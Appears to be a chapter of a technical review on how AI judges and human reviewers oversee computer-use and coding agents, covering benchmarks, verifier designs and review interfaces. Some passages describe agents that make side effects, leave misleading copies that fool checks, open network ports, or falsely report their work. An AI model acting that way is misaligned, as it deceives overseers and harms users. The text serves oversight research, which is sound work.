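An index helps an overseer find the right place in a record, but an agentic judge can also choose what to open. It may be able to search, query, or do both. Searching means looking through the stored record of an episode, such as by opening the calendar agent's screenshots one at a time. Querying means inspecting the environment after the agent has stopped, such as by opening next week's calendar.

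Searching the record changes what the overseer reads, so it may lead them to use evidence they would otherwise have missed. It adds no evidence to the record, so it can't raise the best accuracy that the record allows. Querying the environment can supply evidence that the record lacks.

### Searching a long record

*AgentHorizon* tests judges on 1,373 items made from 166 hours of screen recordings of people performing tasks, usually in two desktop applications. The median item has 121 steps, and 83 items have at least 200.

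To create failures, annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording counts as a success when shown with its own instruction and as a failure when shown with the other. In one failure, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon, then recolors and exports it as requested. Reviewers kept all 850 mismatched items but discarded 327 of the 850 matched ones because of doubts they couldn't resolve.

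Every recording shows competent work, so a judge can't rely on crashes or loops to recognize the failures. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called about 99% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched it. In a related test, a judge with the instruction and only the last screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49%, about the same as guessing. This design doesn't test how well judges handle the crashes, loops and gradual drift of real agents.

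Direct judges received all the screenshots and actions in one request. Agentic judges had the same record as files and chose which to open through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. The table shows results, in percent, for six of the models on the 528 harder items, first as direct judges and then with tools. Missing and malformed answers count as errors.

| Judge model | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
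|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 → 80.9 | 19 → 10 | 44 → 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 → 77.7 | 15 → 10 | 30 → 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 → 69.2 | 53 → 29 | 14 → 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 → 70.4 | 39 → 35 | 6 → 25 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 → 64.6 | 56 → 48 | 5 → 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 → 46.8 | 43 → 68 | 37 → 38 |

With tools, only GPT-5.5 accepted fewer failures and also rejected fewer successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and the two Qwen models accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. Qwen 3.6 27B lost accuracy because it rejected about 42 more of the 227 successes, which outweighed a small drop in false acceptance.

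### Why the effect of searching is uncertain

With tools, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per item across the whole benchmark, Qwen 3.6 27B opened 6, and Gemma 4 31B opened 1. As direct judges, the models received a screenshot for every step, so Qwen and Gemma may have done worse with tools because they opened too few screenshots.

Image quality also differed between the direct and agentic judges. The researchers shrank the direct judges' screenshots to 512 × 332 pixels, and for the Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro they also merged every four screenshots into one image. An agentic judge could open screenshots individually. Sharper images may partly explain GPT-5.5's gain, although Qwen 3.6 27B did better with the merged ones.

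The choice of harness also changed the size of the effect for GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B, but not its direction. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% with a harness called Codex and 77.2% with OpenCode, both above its direct score. Qwen scored 71.6% with Codex, 70.4% with OpenCode and only 51.2% with OpenHands, all below its direct score.

The way the harder items were chosen may exaggerate Qwen's loss on them, because the researchers picked items that three open-weight models, including an earlier Qwen, often misjudged when using tools. On the other 683 items, Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 2.4 points with tools, while GPT-5.5 gained 8.2.

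An experimenter could isolate the effect of searching by giving one judge every screenshot and letting another choose which to open, while keeping the harness and image resolution the same for both.

Searching did not make side effects easy to recognize. With tools, GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly classified 78% of the failures where the agent missed the main goal, but only 24% of those with a harmful side effect. No other model exceeded 13% on side effects. These figures leave out failures that a judge rejected for another reason, so they understate how many the judges caught. But judges did accept some failures with side effects. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which the recording shows a status update going to a company's all-staff channel, which the instruction had not requested.

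### Searching for the cause of a failure

Judges may also stop searching too early. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a related task, where the judge knows that an episode failed and has to find the cause. The judges had read-only tools for opening the stored records. After a judge's first answer, the researchers continued the session, either telling it three times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined, or only asking it to reconsider.

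The new test set contains 50 failed runs with a median record length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.61 when it kept searching, but only to 0.48 when it reconsidered without searching further. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.36 to 0.57 either way, so reconsidering was enough for that model.

Searching also helped on a larger set of 148 records with a median length of 100,000 tokens, where both models improved more by searching than by reconsidering. Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 as the distinct material it had read increased from about 20,000 to 24,000 tokens. A majority vote of four independent answers scored only 0.43 and cost almost twice as much.

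Continued searching did not help with short records, where the judge had probably read nearly everything before its first answer. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.52 to 0.44 on 126 records with a median length of 2,400 tokens. Raj and colleagues suggest that the repeated prompts pressured the judge into abandoning correct answers.

Every run in these tests had failed, so the tests don't show how continued searching affects verdicts on successful runs. As in Shen and colleagues' test, a judge told to look for mistakes might find them in good work. Anyone who wants to use this method for verdicts should therefore include successful runs and measure how often the judge wrongly rejects them.

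### Querying the environment

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues gave judges access to evidence outside the record. The benchmark has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the judge could inspect the final state, which the researchers rebuilt by replaying the agent's actions. For web research, the judge could open websites to check the agent's claims.

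The researchers ran two models on the full benchmark with and without tools. Tools raised average F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models scored higher with tools in all seven task categories.

But F1 doesn't count correctly rejected failures, and tools didn't always help judges catch bad work. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate fell from 37% to 9%. On file tasks, tools mainly helped DeepSeek confirm good work. Its false rejection rate fell from 30% to 9%, but its false acceptance rate barely changed, at 49%. On one kind of web research, DeepSeek's false acceptance rate rose from 21% to 36%.

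The researchers attribute 78–100% of DeepSeek's remaining errors with tools, depending on the category, to misreading what the tools returned or reasoning wrongly from correct evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge found that one copy of each duplicate was still outside the folder and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but accepted the work because it thought the agent's interpretation was defensible.

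### VeriCUA and firm verdicts

The verifier in *VeriCUA* can decline to give a verdict. It first explores the environment, writes a list of requirements, and chooses checks for each one. It can look at the screen or read files, databases and settings. An agent's claim can suggest where to look but can't establish that a requirement was met. The verifier then applies these rules:

- A requirement is met if a check of saved data confirms it.
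- A requirement is unmet if two separate checks refute it.
- The verdict is success if every mandatory requirement is met, and failure if any is unmet.
- Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

The researchers tested the verifier on 361 episodes from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They compared it with a judge that received only the instruction and the last screenshot. False acceptance fell from 27.9% to 13.9%, and the verifier gave a firm verdict on 78% of the episodes. The published figures imply roughly these counts:

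| Reference label | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 114 | 4 | 42 | 160 |
| Failed | 28 | 136 | 37 | 201 |

The 13.9% is 28 out of 201 failures, and the 201 include 37 on which the verifier abstained. Without those 37, it accepted 28 of 164, or 17%. The paper counts abstentions as rejections in overall accuracy, so an abstention is scored as correct on a failure and wrong on a success. By that measure, the verifier's accuracy is 79.5%, compared with 73.4% for the last-screenshot judge. Its accuracy on firm verdicts alone is 88.7%, but that figure excludes the episodes that were hardest for it to judge.

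The verifier's false rejection rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. If they count as rejections, the rate is 29%, compared with 25% for the last-screenshot judge, but the verifier firmly rejected only about 4 of the 160 successes.

Episodes on which the verifier abstains still need a judgment. If the last-screenshot judge decided them with its usual error rates, the combined system would accept about 19% of all failures and reject about 9% of all successes, which is still better than the last-screenshot judge alone. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the episodes that the verifier couldn't settle are likely to be harder than average. Experimenters should publish the full table of acceptances, rejections and abstentions so that others can calculate the figures for their own use.

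Label errors make the size of the improvement uncertain. The researchers report that about 18 of the verifier's 28 false acceptances were probably successes that OSWorld's check had wrongly marked as failures. The last-screenshot judge's 56 false acceptances may include similar errors, so correcting only the verifier's figure would make the comparison unfair.

The two judges also differed in their procedures and in how much computation they used. A test on phone tasks isolates the effect of access better, because it used the same verifier with and without the ability to read stored data:

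| Checks allowed | False acceptances | Recall | Firm verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 3 of 41 | 57.6% | 45% |
| Screen and stored data | 3 of 41 | 87.9% | 82% |

Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an application's stored data. In this small test, querying saved data mainly let the verifier confirm good work that it couldn't confirm from the screen, and did not lead it to accept more failed work.

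### Choosing what to check and when to stop

An overseer with access still has to choose which checks are worth making. A different 2026 paper with the same name, *VeriCUA* from Southwest Jiaotong University, Tsinghua University and others, trains a judge to make that choice. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes proves failure. The trained judge looked for such a slide, while GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

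Without this training, judge models ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the reference labels on an average of 68–70% of episodes across three benchmarks. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 74%. On the desktop tasks it scored 82.0%, while GPT-5.4 without the training scored 81.9%, so its advantage came from the phone and web tasks.

### How to query safely

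A query can destroy evidence or alter what the next overseer sees. A safe procedure, based largely on the one for phone tasks in the Google and University of Hong Kong *VeriCUA*, has these steps:

1. Before the episode, save the starting state of every application the agent could change.
2. When the agent stops, take a snapshot of the whole machine before any overseer inspects it.
3. Give each overseer a fresh copy restored from the snapshot.
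4. Allow only commands from a fixed list of read-only checks, and block any input that could smuggle in another command.
5. Find out where the application stores its data before writing a check.
6. Compare the final state with the starting state, including data that the task did not mention.
7. Confirm that the stored data is the same after the checks as before them.

A snapshot is safer than replaying the agent's actions. The researchers from Southwest Jiaotong and Tsinghua note that a replay may end differently, and that screenshots can't confirm whether the replay restored details such as unsaved edits. They tested only episodes whose outcome stayed the same in six replays, which may have removed some of the cases that are hardest to check.

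### Queries that change the state or look in the wrong place

An overseer can change the environment just by inspecting it. Opening an unread email may mark it as read, which matters if the task was to leave the inbox untouched. The Google and Hong Kong verifier reads the phone's clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. Telling the overseer not to repair the agent's work helps, but blocking edits is safer.

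A check can also run without errors but read the wrong data. In tests with scientific software, a model wrote a checking script for each task without first exploring the application, and some scripts read the wrong location. The scripts accepted 21.7% of failed episodes, compared with 5.4% for the verifier that explored first. *OpenComputer* reduces this risk by listing the kinds of data each application stores, writing a query for each, and testing the queries as software.

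An agent can also leave misleading evidence. Suppose a user asks for changes to a budget spreadsheet and the agent saves a correct copy under another name. A check that opens the copy would pass even if the original hadn't changed. The final check in *StateAct* (2026) has to find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence found only in a side file that the agent created. The checking model isn't given the agent's messages or plan, so they can't lead it to the wrong file.

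Failing to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because the overseer may have searched the wrong folder. They should confirm the location before rejecting an episode on that basis.

### Actions that leave nothing to inspect

Some actions happen outside the environment the overseer can query. A payment may exist only in the bank's records, and an agent could delete its copy of an email after sending it. The overseer also needs the trajectory for these actions, as for skipped steps.

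Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested verifiers with different access on 100 simulated personal-assistant episodes. People had labelled whether each of 2,586 requirements was met. The table shows how well each verifier identified unmet requirements, using GPT-5.6 Sol in every case (F1 scores):

| Verifier | Access | All requirements | Requirements about process |
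|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron, the researchers' own | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Archipelago | States before and after | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Autorubric | Agent's reply | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Sauron's lead was larger for requirements about process, which often can't be checked from the final state. But Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both sources and scored lowest overall, so access alone doesn't explain Sauron's result. Sauron also checks each claim against its source before using it in a verdict. In one episode, the investigating model produced a claim that the agent had emailed a report, and Sauron rejected the claim because it couldn't retrieve the cited source.

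Requiring evidence makes an overseer less likely to credit an agent for an email it never sent, but it can also lead the overseer to penalize an agent that did send one. Sauron treats a requirement as unmet if it can't determine within its budget whether the agent met it. An experimenter should report such cases as abstentions, because counting them as failures hides how often the overseer's view lacked evidence.

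The best remedy is to record the agent's outside actions as they happen. In a test environment, a simulated mail server or payment service can save every request it receives, and the overseer can query that record. With real services, the software running the agent can save each outgoing request and the service's response where the agent can't edit them. If neither record exists, the overseer should abstain from judging that requirement.

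## Presenting an episode to a human reviewer

An agentic judge can run dozens of checks on one episode, but a person often has only a few minutes and one screen, so the screen's layout may affect which mistakes they catch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this with Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

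### Reading the full record

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could see everything Magentic-UI normally shows, including the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 ticket-price calculations were wrong.

The ticket task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The 10 of 12 figure includes errors that people noticed but couldn't fix, so it isn't a false acceptance rate.

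The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching.

In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log that listed three items in the cart when the browser showed only two.

Nine participants complained that the record was too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many looked mainly at the final result, and three had doubts about the agent's process but decided not to check.

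### A flowchart, a cited summary or a checklist

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- *Citation* gave the answer with a short written justification, in which underlined phrases opened screenshots.
- *Specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one completed, and the assumptions the agent had made.

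Participants returned to finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

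Specification did best, but each display had its own tasks, and only two of the three tasks per display had wrong answers. Even if we ignore that, the 26-point gap between Specification and Flowchart has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +54 points.

Participants also spent over two minutes longer per task with Specification. They could always open the full Magentic-UI record, and did so eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. Some found the checklist hard to connect to what the agent had done, which may have led them to check more carefully. If so, part of the gain came from the extra checking rather than the list itself.

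On average, reviewers ranked the full record last for overall preference but first for usefulness in checking an answer, so asking reviewers which display they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another wrote that they would have followed a similar process.

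An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step. In the calendar example, a flowchart might show "open the meeting", "delete it" and "confirm". It would look the same whether the agent had selected "This event" or "All events".

Suppose the process looks reasonable in 95% of successful episodes and 80% of failed ones. If an overseer initially thinks success and failure are equally likely, seeing a reasonable process should raise their estimate of the chance of success only to 54%, while seeing an unreasonable one should lower it to 20%. The overseer therefore has good reason to investigate when the process looks strange, but little reason to approve an episode just because its process looks sensible.

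Participants used the agent's process to find errors. One noticed that the agent had never read the individual reviews it needed to check. Participants struggled when a display separated facts from the steps that produced them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore kept the process in their next design, but had users reach it mainly through the checklist.

The mere presence of evidence could also mislead people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

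### More confidence without better error detection

For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising features in one display. It contained the full record, a short cited summary, and lists of requirements and assumptions that linked to highlighted text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original display.

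Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish. The published accuracy and timing figures also let us work out how many verdicts of each kind there were:

| Answer and verdict | Original display: verdicts | Original display: confidence (1–7) | Combined display: verdicts | Combined display: confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 13 | 3.5 | 13 | 4.2 |
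| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 | 3.6 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Right answer, accepted | 22 | 5.1 | 24 | 4.7 |
| Right answer, rejected | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | – |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a false acceptance rate of 46%. Accuracy improved only because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer. With the original display, they were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones (3.6 compared with 5.1). With the combined display, they were about equally confident in both, so sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would no longer pick out the mistakes. The finding is based on 11 verdicts per display, and the confidence interval for the rise only just excludes zero.

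Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the combined display and 271 seconds with the original. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as finding errors faster, but the confidence interval for the effect includes zero.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) provide better evidence that links to sources save time. They tested HANSEL, a tool for checking answers from web agents. It selects the pages that support an answer, reopens them with the agent's filters and searches applied, and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen participants checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any errors they found. They used HANSEL for four answers and a display with the final answer and source links for the other four. They could see the agent's full list of steps with both.

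Participants reported less effort with the tool, and their correct responses took an average of 130 seconds with it and 168 without it. They answered correctly in 46 of 56 cases with the tool and 42 of 56 without it. This is a gain of 7 percentage points, but the confidence interval is about −8 to +22 points if the responses are treated as independent, so any improvement in accuracy is uncertain, as in the Microsoft study.

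### Check marks written from the agent's account

The green check marks may help explain the rise in confidence in the third Microsoft study. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

A reviewer could easily mistake a check mark based only on the agent's own report for the result of an independent check. The same claim might then appear in the record, the final answer and the checklist, which could lead the reviewer to count it three times. One participant said the check marks made the system seem "100% confident".

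Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that incorrect check marks might have contributed to the higher confidence, but they didn't test this. The combined display also added highlights, links, a summary and the list of assumptions, any of which could have reassured people. An experiment could isolate the effect of the marks by comparing the same display with no marks, with marks based on the agent's claims, and with marks from an independent check. The reviewers should see some runs in which the agent's claims are false.

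Reviewers can remain overconfident even after looking more closely at an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people working with a programming agent, participants were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects.

### AgentTrace: finding what the agent changed

The Microsoft studies asked whether an answer was right. Reviewers may also need to know what else an agent did, especially if it can install software or change settings. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, designed a display called AgentTrace for this purpose. It has five parts:

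- a timeline of the agent's steps
- a map of the files, services and other resources it touched
- a history of the permissions it used
- the trigger for each action, such as the user's request or text on a web page
- a list of changes that remain after the task

Twelve participants reviewed three scenarios with a mock-up of AgentTrace and with a chat-style summary plus a simplified log. In one scenario, the agent completed its task but also opened a network port and left a program running in the background. These are the average results:

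| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the agent did | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Planted risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Self-rated confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Self-rated "calibrated trust", out of 7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

The first three rows measure performance, and the increase in risky actions found is the most relevant to oversight. With the summary and log, participants tended to notice obvious actions such as installing a package but miss edits to configuration files and background programs.

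The last two rows report opinions, so a higher rating shows only that participants felt better able to judge. Calibrated trust means trusting an agent more when it deserves it and less when it doesn't, so measuring it requires comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. The third Microsoft study shows why ratings alone aren't enough.

The detection result also has limits. Peng and Li count the planted risks that people found but not the harmless actions they flagged, so participants might have found more risks only because they flagged more actions overall. Everyone saw each scenario with both displays and could remember it the second time. AgentTrace probably also contained facts missing from the simplified log, in which case part of the gain came from the extra evidence rather than the layout.

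A smaller study, *AgentGUI* (2026), gives better evidence about layout because it compared two interfaces that offered the same categories of information. Its eight participants answered 93% of questions about a run correctly with the new interface and 80% with the older one. The questions were factual, such as what files the agent had produced, so someone could answer them all correctly and still misjudge whether the agent had succeeded.

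### Sidekick: watching an agent while doing other work

Reviewers may also have to notice an agent's errors while it is still running and they are busy with something else. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people solve arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The agent made two planned errors in each of three columns. Participants lost four times as many points for a wrong entry as they gained for a correct one, so they had a strong reason to watch.

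Participants used three displays. The first was an ordinary chat window, and the second added a small window with a text summary of the agent's current work. The third, Sidekick, also showed a screenshot in the small window and a color that changed from green to yellow, orange or red as problems accumulated. When people returned to the agent, Sidekick replayed what the agent had done, with spoken commentary and highlights.

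| Display | Average errors in the spreadsheet | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.51 | 148 |
| Chat and text summary | 2.32 | 139 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 163 |

Sidekick reduced errors without a significant change in how often people switched to the agent or how long they watched it. The evidence for better overall performance is weaker, because Sidekick's advantage over chat in total score was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

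Participants left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat, but they reported similar trust in all three systems and similar confidence in their own work. Trust ratings alone would not have shown the improvement, although participants did rate Sidekick as better for noticing errors in time.

Sidekick also uses a model to detect errors by comparing the screen before and after each action, and it pauses the agent after more than eight errors in a row. It keeps the agent paused during a replay. The study therefore doesn't separate the effects of the display from those of automatic error detection and extra time to review.

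The color may also have mattered less than participants thought. It turned yellow only after more than three errors in a row, so an isolated wrong score might not have changed it. The text-summary window's color never changed, and one participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". Like a green check mark based on the agent's claim, that color could reassure people without giving them any information about the agent's work.

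### Larger studies, time pressure and multiple agents

The largest relevant controlled study tested plans rather than finished episodes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 people as they reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

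Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises had no clear added benefit. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a display by how users rate it. The result supports drawing attention to assumptions, but these participants had to think about them, while those in the Microsoft studies could skim a list.

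No published experiment seems to vary the time people have to review an agent episode. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice, and a measure of their reliance on it rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. A hurried reviewer might likewise depend more on an agent's summary or check marks. If so, a display tested without a deadline could perform worse in a busy workplace.

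There also seems to be no experiment that varies how many agents one person oversees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, notes that existing examples don't establish how much human involvement is right, especially when people supervise many agents at once. Participants in the first Microsoft study ran three tasks at once, but no comparison group ran just one. In the Sidekick study, the work competing for participants' attention was arithmetic, not another agent.

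Live supervision may also make people stricter without making them better judges. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. This could also end good runs. Supervisors also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, which were shown on a split screen.

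### Designing the overview

The evidence favors a short overview that links to the full record, mainly because it saves reviewers time. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to scan the main points before opening the details. Zhang and colleagues found that only 25% of the steps in 96 web episodes contained evidence needed to check the answer, so most of a full record would distract a reviewer who is checking only the answer.

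However, an overview built only around the answer could hide side effects. HANSEL instructs the model to leave out abandoned plans, but an agent might have made changes while pursuing one. So the overview should also list lasting changes, as AgentTrace does, whether or not they relate to the answer.

Here is how an overview of the aquarium task might look. It combines problems that participants encountered in different runs, and assumes that the user asked for prices from the official website:

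| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adult ticket price | Confirmed | Recorded price page, with the amount highlighted |
| Youth ticket price | Not found | Agent used an estimate; link to the pages it searched |
| Prices come from the official website | Contradicted | Recorded address belongs to another site |
| Family lives outside Washington State | Assumption | Residency box left unticked; changing it may change the answer |

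"Not found" and "contradicted" call for different responses. If the evidence contradicts a requirement, the reviewer can reject the answer. If the agent didn't find a price, someone needs to look for it, and the reviewer needs to know where the agent has already searched. Using the same red mark for both would hide this difference, and a green check mark beside the estimate would hide that the price wasn't found.

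The overview should list the agent's assumptions, because users often leave details out of a request and an agent can't reasonably ask about every one. The most useful entries explain how a different choice would affect the result. Participants suggested putting the most important assumptions first and letting users change them. To make people consider the list, the display could ask them to confirm or reject the one or two most important assumptions before approving the episode.

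The status of each requirement should come from recorded evidence or an independent check. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the display should show "agent reports" instead of a check mark. In the calendar example, "Thursday's meeting deleted" could be confirmed, while "other meetings unchanged" should remain "not checked" until someone compares the calendar before and after the run.

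A real product would need software to write these entries, and the software would make mistakes. HANSEL missed 14% of the pages that its researchers had marked as evidence, and it sometimes presented the model's own reasoning as if it were text on the page. The software would also have to identify assumptions that the agent never pointed out to the user. Sun and colleagues test monitors on a similar task in AgentMonBench.

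A short list of assumptions could mean that the agent made few or that the software missed some. Two participants in the third Microsoft study suspected that the software had missed some when they saw few or none. An experimenter should test the display with the software's actual output, including its omissions and false check marks, because results from a hand-made version may be too favorable.

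## Showing a reviewer the code changes an agent made

Web agents' work needs a purpose-built overview, but programmers already have a standard way to present code changes, the pull request. A programmer or an agent submits a set of proposed changes with a description, and a reviewer decides whether to merge them into the project. The reviewer mainly looks at the diff, which lists the lines added and removed.

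### What each view of a change can expose

| View | What it can expose | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | A wrong condition, a deleted safeguard or an unrelated edit | Conflicts with code that the agent did not touch |
| Surrounding code | Conflicts with the rest of the program, duplicated functions | Faults that occur only with particular data |
| Test results | Faults in behavior that a test covers | Faults in behavior that no test covers, and poor code quality |
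| Agent's description | A misread request, or a gap that the agent admits | Anything the agent did not notice or report |
| Session log | Skipped checks, and commands that changed something outside the code | Whether the final code is right |
| Runnable copy | Wrong behavior on any input the reviewer tries | Wrong behavior on other inputs, and poor code quality |

The description is the agent's testimony and, as Yang and colleagues found, may be false.

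### A 600-line change that alters one scoring rule

Suppose a university asks an agent to split a long grading program into smaller files without changing anyone's grade. The agent adds 310 lines and removes 290, and all 84 tests pass. The old program took 10 points off work that was more than two days late. The new one also takes 10 points off work that is exactly two days late:

```
grading.py
-    if days_late > 2:
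-        score = score - 10

penalties.py
+    if days_late >= 2:
+        score = score - 10
```

The diff contains the evidence, but a reviewer can miss it. The two versions of the rule are in different files, separated by hundreds of harmless lines, and the reviewer has to match them up and notice one extra symbol.

The test output shows only that 84 tests passed. The tests cover work handed in on time and work five days late, and the old and new rules give the same result in each case. A correct change would produce identical output, so no reviewer could detect the fault from the test results alone.

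A behavioral comparison runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and lists the differences. For work that would otherwise score 70, it would show:

| Days late | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |

If 40 of last year's 2,000 submissions were exactly two days late, the comparison would list 40 changed grades. The university didn't ask for any grades to change, so each change is an error, and the reviewer can reject the work without finding the faulty line.

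The comparison can reveal the fault only if its inputs trigger it. Only 2% of these submissions do, so a random sample of 20 would have a 33% chance of including one, while a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. The result is also harder to interpret when the task is supposed to change the program's behavior, because the reviewer has to separate intended differences from unintended ones. Sun and colleagues' monitors faced similar changes in SilentSwap.

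### What passing tests leave out

Real tests have similar gaps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an incorrect patch to the PolyFit function. The patch passed because the test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. It also warns about patches that make additional changes to a program's behavior, as the grading agent did.

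Tests that come with a change may not show that the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers timed, 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. A reviewer can check whether the new tests detect the change by running them on the old code. If the agent was supposed to fix something, at least one test should fail there.

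Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, often reject code that passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for three open-source projects. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from an AI model.

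The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much their verdicts can vary. After adjusting for this, METR still found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The models were released between 2024 and late 2025 and had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. The changes were small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), so the study is weak evidence about 600-line changes.

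Tests can cover some of the maintainers' additional requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raise during review, such as compatibility, into separate tests. Many repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed these.

### Looks Fine to Me: checking without finding the defect

Reviewers can run their own tests when the supplied checks aren't enough. *Looks Fine to Me* studied how well people do this. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions, had an obvious defect that failed the checks for another two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed for the last two. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

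Participants could read and edit the code, reopen the requirements, run their own examples and question the agent. Here are the results for the silent defects:

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their other classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
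| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

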